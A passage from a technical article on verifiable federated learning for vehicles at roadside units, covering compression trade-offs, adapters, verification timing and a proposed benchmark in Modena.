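Compression saves the most time when the connection is slow. Nautilus vehicles send only the largest entries of their updates. They send 30% of the entries while accuracy is rising quickly, 10% when it rises slowly and all of them when it stops rising. Wu and colleagues compared this with fixed settings for 50 vehicles:

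| Entries sent | Data uploaded to reach 75% accuracy | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 30.1 GB | 80.2% |
| Always 30% | 9.1 GB | 79.6% |
| Always 10% | 1.8 GB | 75.9% |
| Adjusted during training | 2.6 GB | 79.1% |

For one ResNet-18 update, 10% of the entries at 8 bits each take up 1.1 MB. The vehicle also has to tell the RSU which entries it sent, which adds 1.4 MB at one bit per parameter. Sending both takes 2 seconds at 10 Mbit/s. But in rounds where accuracy has stopped rising, the vehicle sends every entry, which takes 18 seconds at 16 bits each and 36 seconds at 32 bits.

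Sending only the largest entries is harder to combine with masking. If each vehicle chooses its own entries, the masks no longer cancel, and the choice itself reveals something about the vehicle's data. The vehicles could instead all send the same randomly chosen entries in a given round, which preserves the masks and the tags but probably discards more useful information.

Another option is to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. A layer with a 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 parameters. An adapter for it might consist of two matrices, 512 × 8 and 8 × 512, whose product the model adds to the original matrix, so that only 8,192 parameters need training.

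An update to adapters totalling 112,000 parameters, or 1% of ResNet-18, would take up 0.45 MB. Even one commitment per parameter would add only 3.6 MB, or about 3 seconds of upload time. For a model of roughly this size and 100 participants, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate that producing the proof would take under two minutes and checking it would take 9 seconds. Adapters could therefore make public proofs practical for vehicles if the existing model needs only small changes.

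Averaging an adapter's two matrices separately can also give a different result from averaging their products. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, and one vehicle trains them to 1 and 2 while another trains them to 3 and 4. The products are 2 and 12, which average to 7, but the separate averages are 2 and 3, whose product is 6. A tag check would pass because both averages are correct. Keeping one matrix fixed and training only the other avoids the problem.

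### Checking later or somewhere else

A vehicle can verify the result after leaving the RSU. It could upload its update at one junction, collect the total and the tag at another, and check the total while parked.

Zhou's scheme is well suited to vehicles that join during training because they need no key exchange with other vehicles. They receive the shared keys from the two servers and can check the current model before training on it, even if they missed the round that produced it. However, each newcomer is one more vehicle that could leak the keys.

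As with batched checks and challenge periods, other vehicles may train on a false total before anyone finds the error. They can then return to an earlier model, but they lose the training done since. A longer deadline would clearly improve spot checks, because an honest vehicle could send its proof from the next place with a connection. It would have to keep a copy of the update until then.

Moving the work to the cloud helps when the RSU's processor is the bottleneck. The 21 RSU sites in Modena's test area share a fast network, according to Savarese and colleagues, so RSUs like these could forward updates to a larger computer. The vehicle would still have to send the same amount of data by radio, and 358 MB of commitments would take nearly five minutes. Unless there is a public proof, the vehicle also has to trust whoever does the checking, as with SealAgg's three servers.

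A vehicle could also bypass the RSU and upload over the mobile network for as long as it needs. This removes the 36-second limit, but it also means that updates are no longer averaged near the vehicles.

### A benchmark that would settle the matter

A useful test would have ten cars drive past a working RSU at 30 and 60 km/h, using the computers already installed in production vehicles. Modena would be suitable because its test area already has the roadside equipment and an open radio platform. The test should compare plain averaging with each approach, both for an adapter of about 100,000 parameters and for the full ResNet-18. Every scheme should start from the same 32-bit update, so that any longer number format it uses counts as overhead.

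The main result should be the share of honest updates included in a verified total, measured at the start of the next round and again an hour later. The researchers should also report the data sent in each direction and both the average time and the slowest vehicle's time. The test should include rounds in which the roadside unit drops or changes updates, because a fast scheme is inadequate if it misses these errors.

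If tags on the full model reach nearly as many vehicles as plain averaging, they are lightweight enough for the roadside. If public proofs succeed with adapters but not with the full model, researchers should state the model size whenever they call such a proof practical. If plain averaging also misses most vehicles, the radio link is the main obstacle, and faster verification won't help much.
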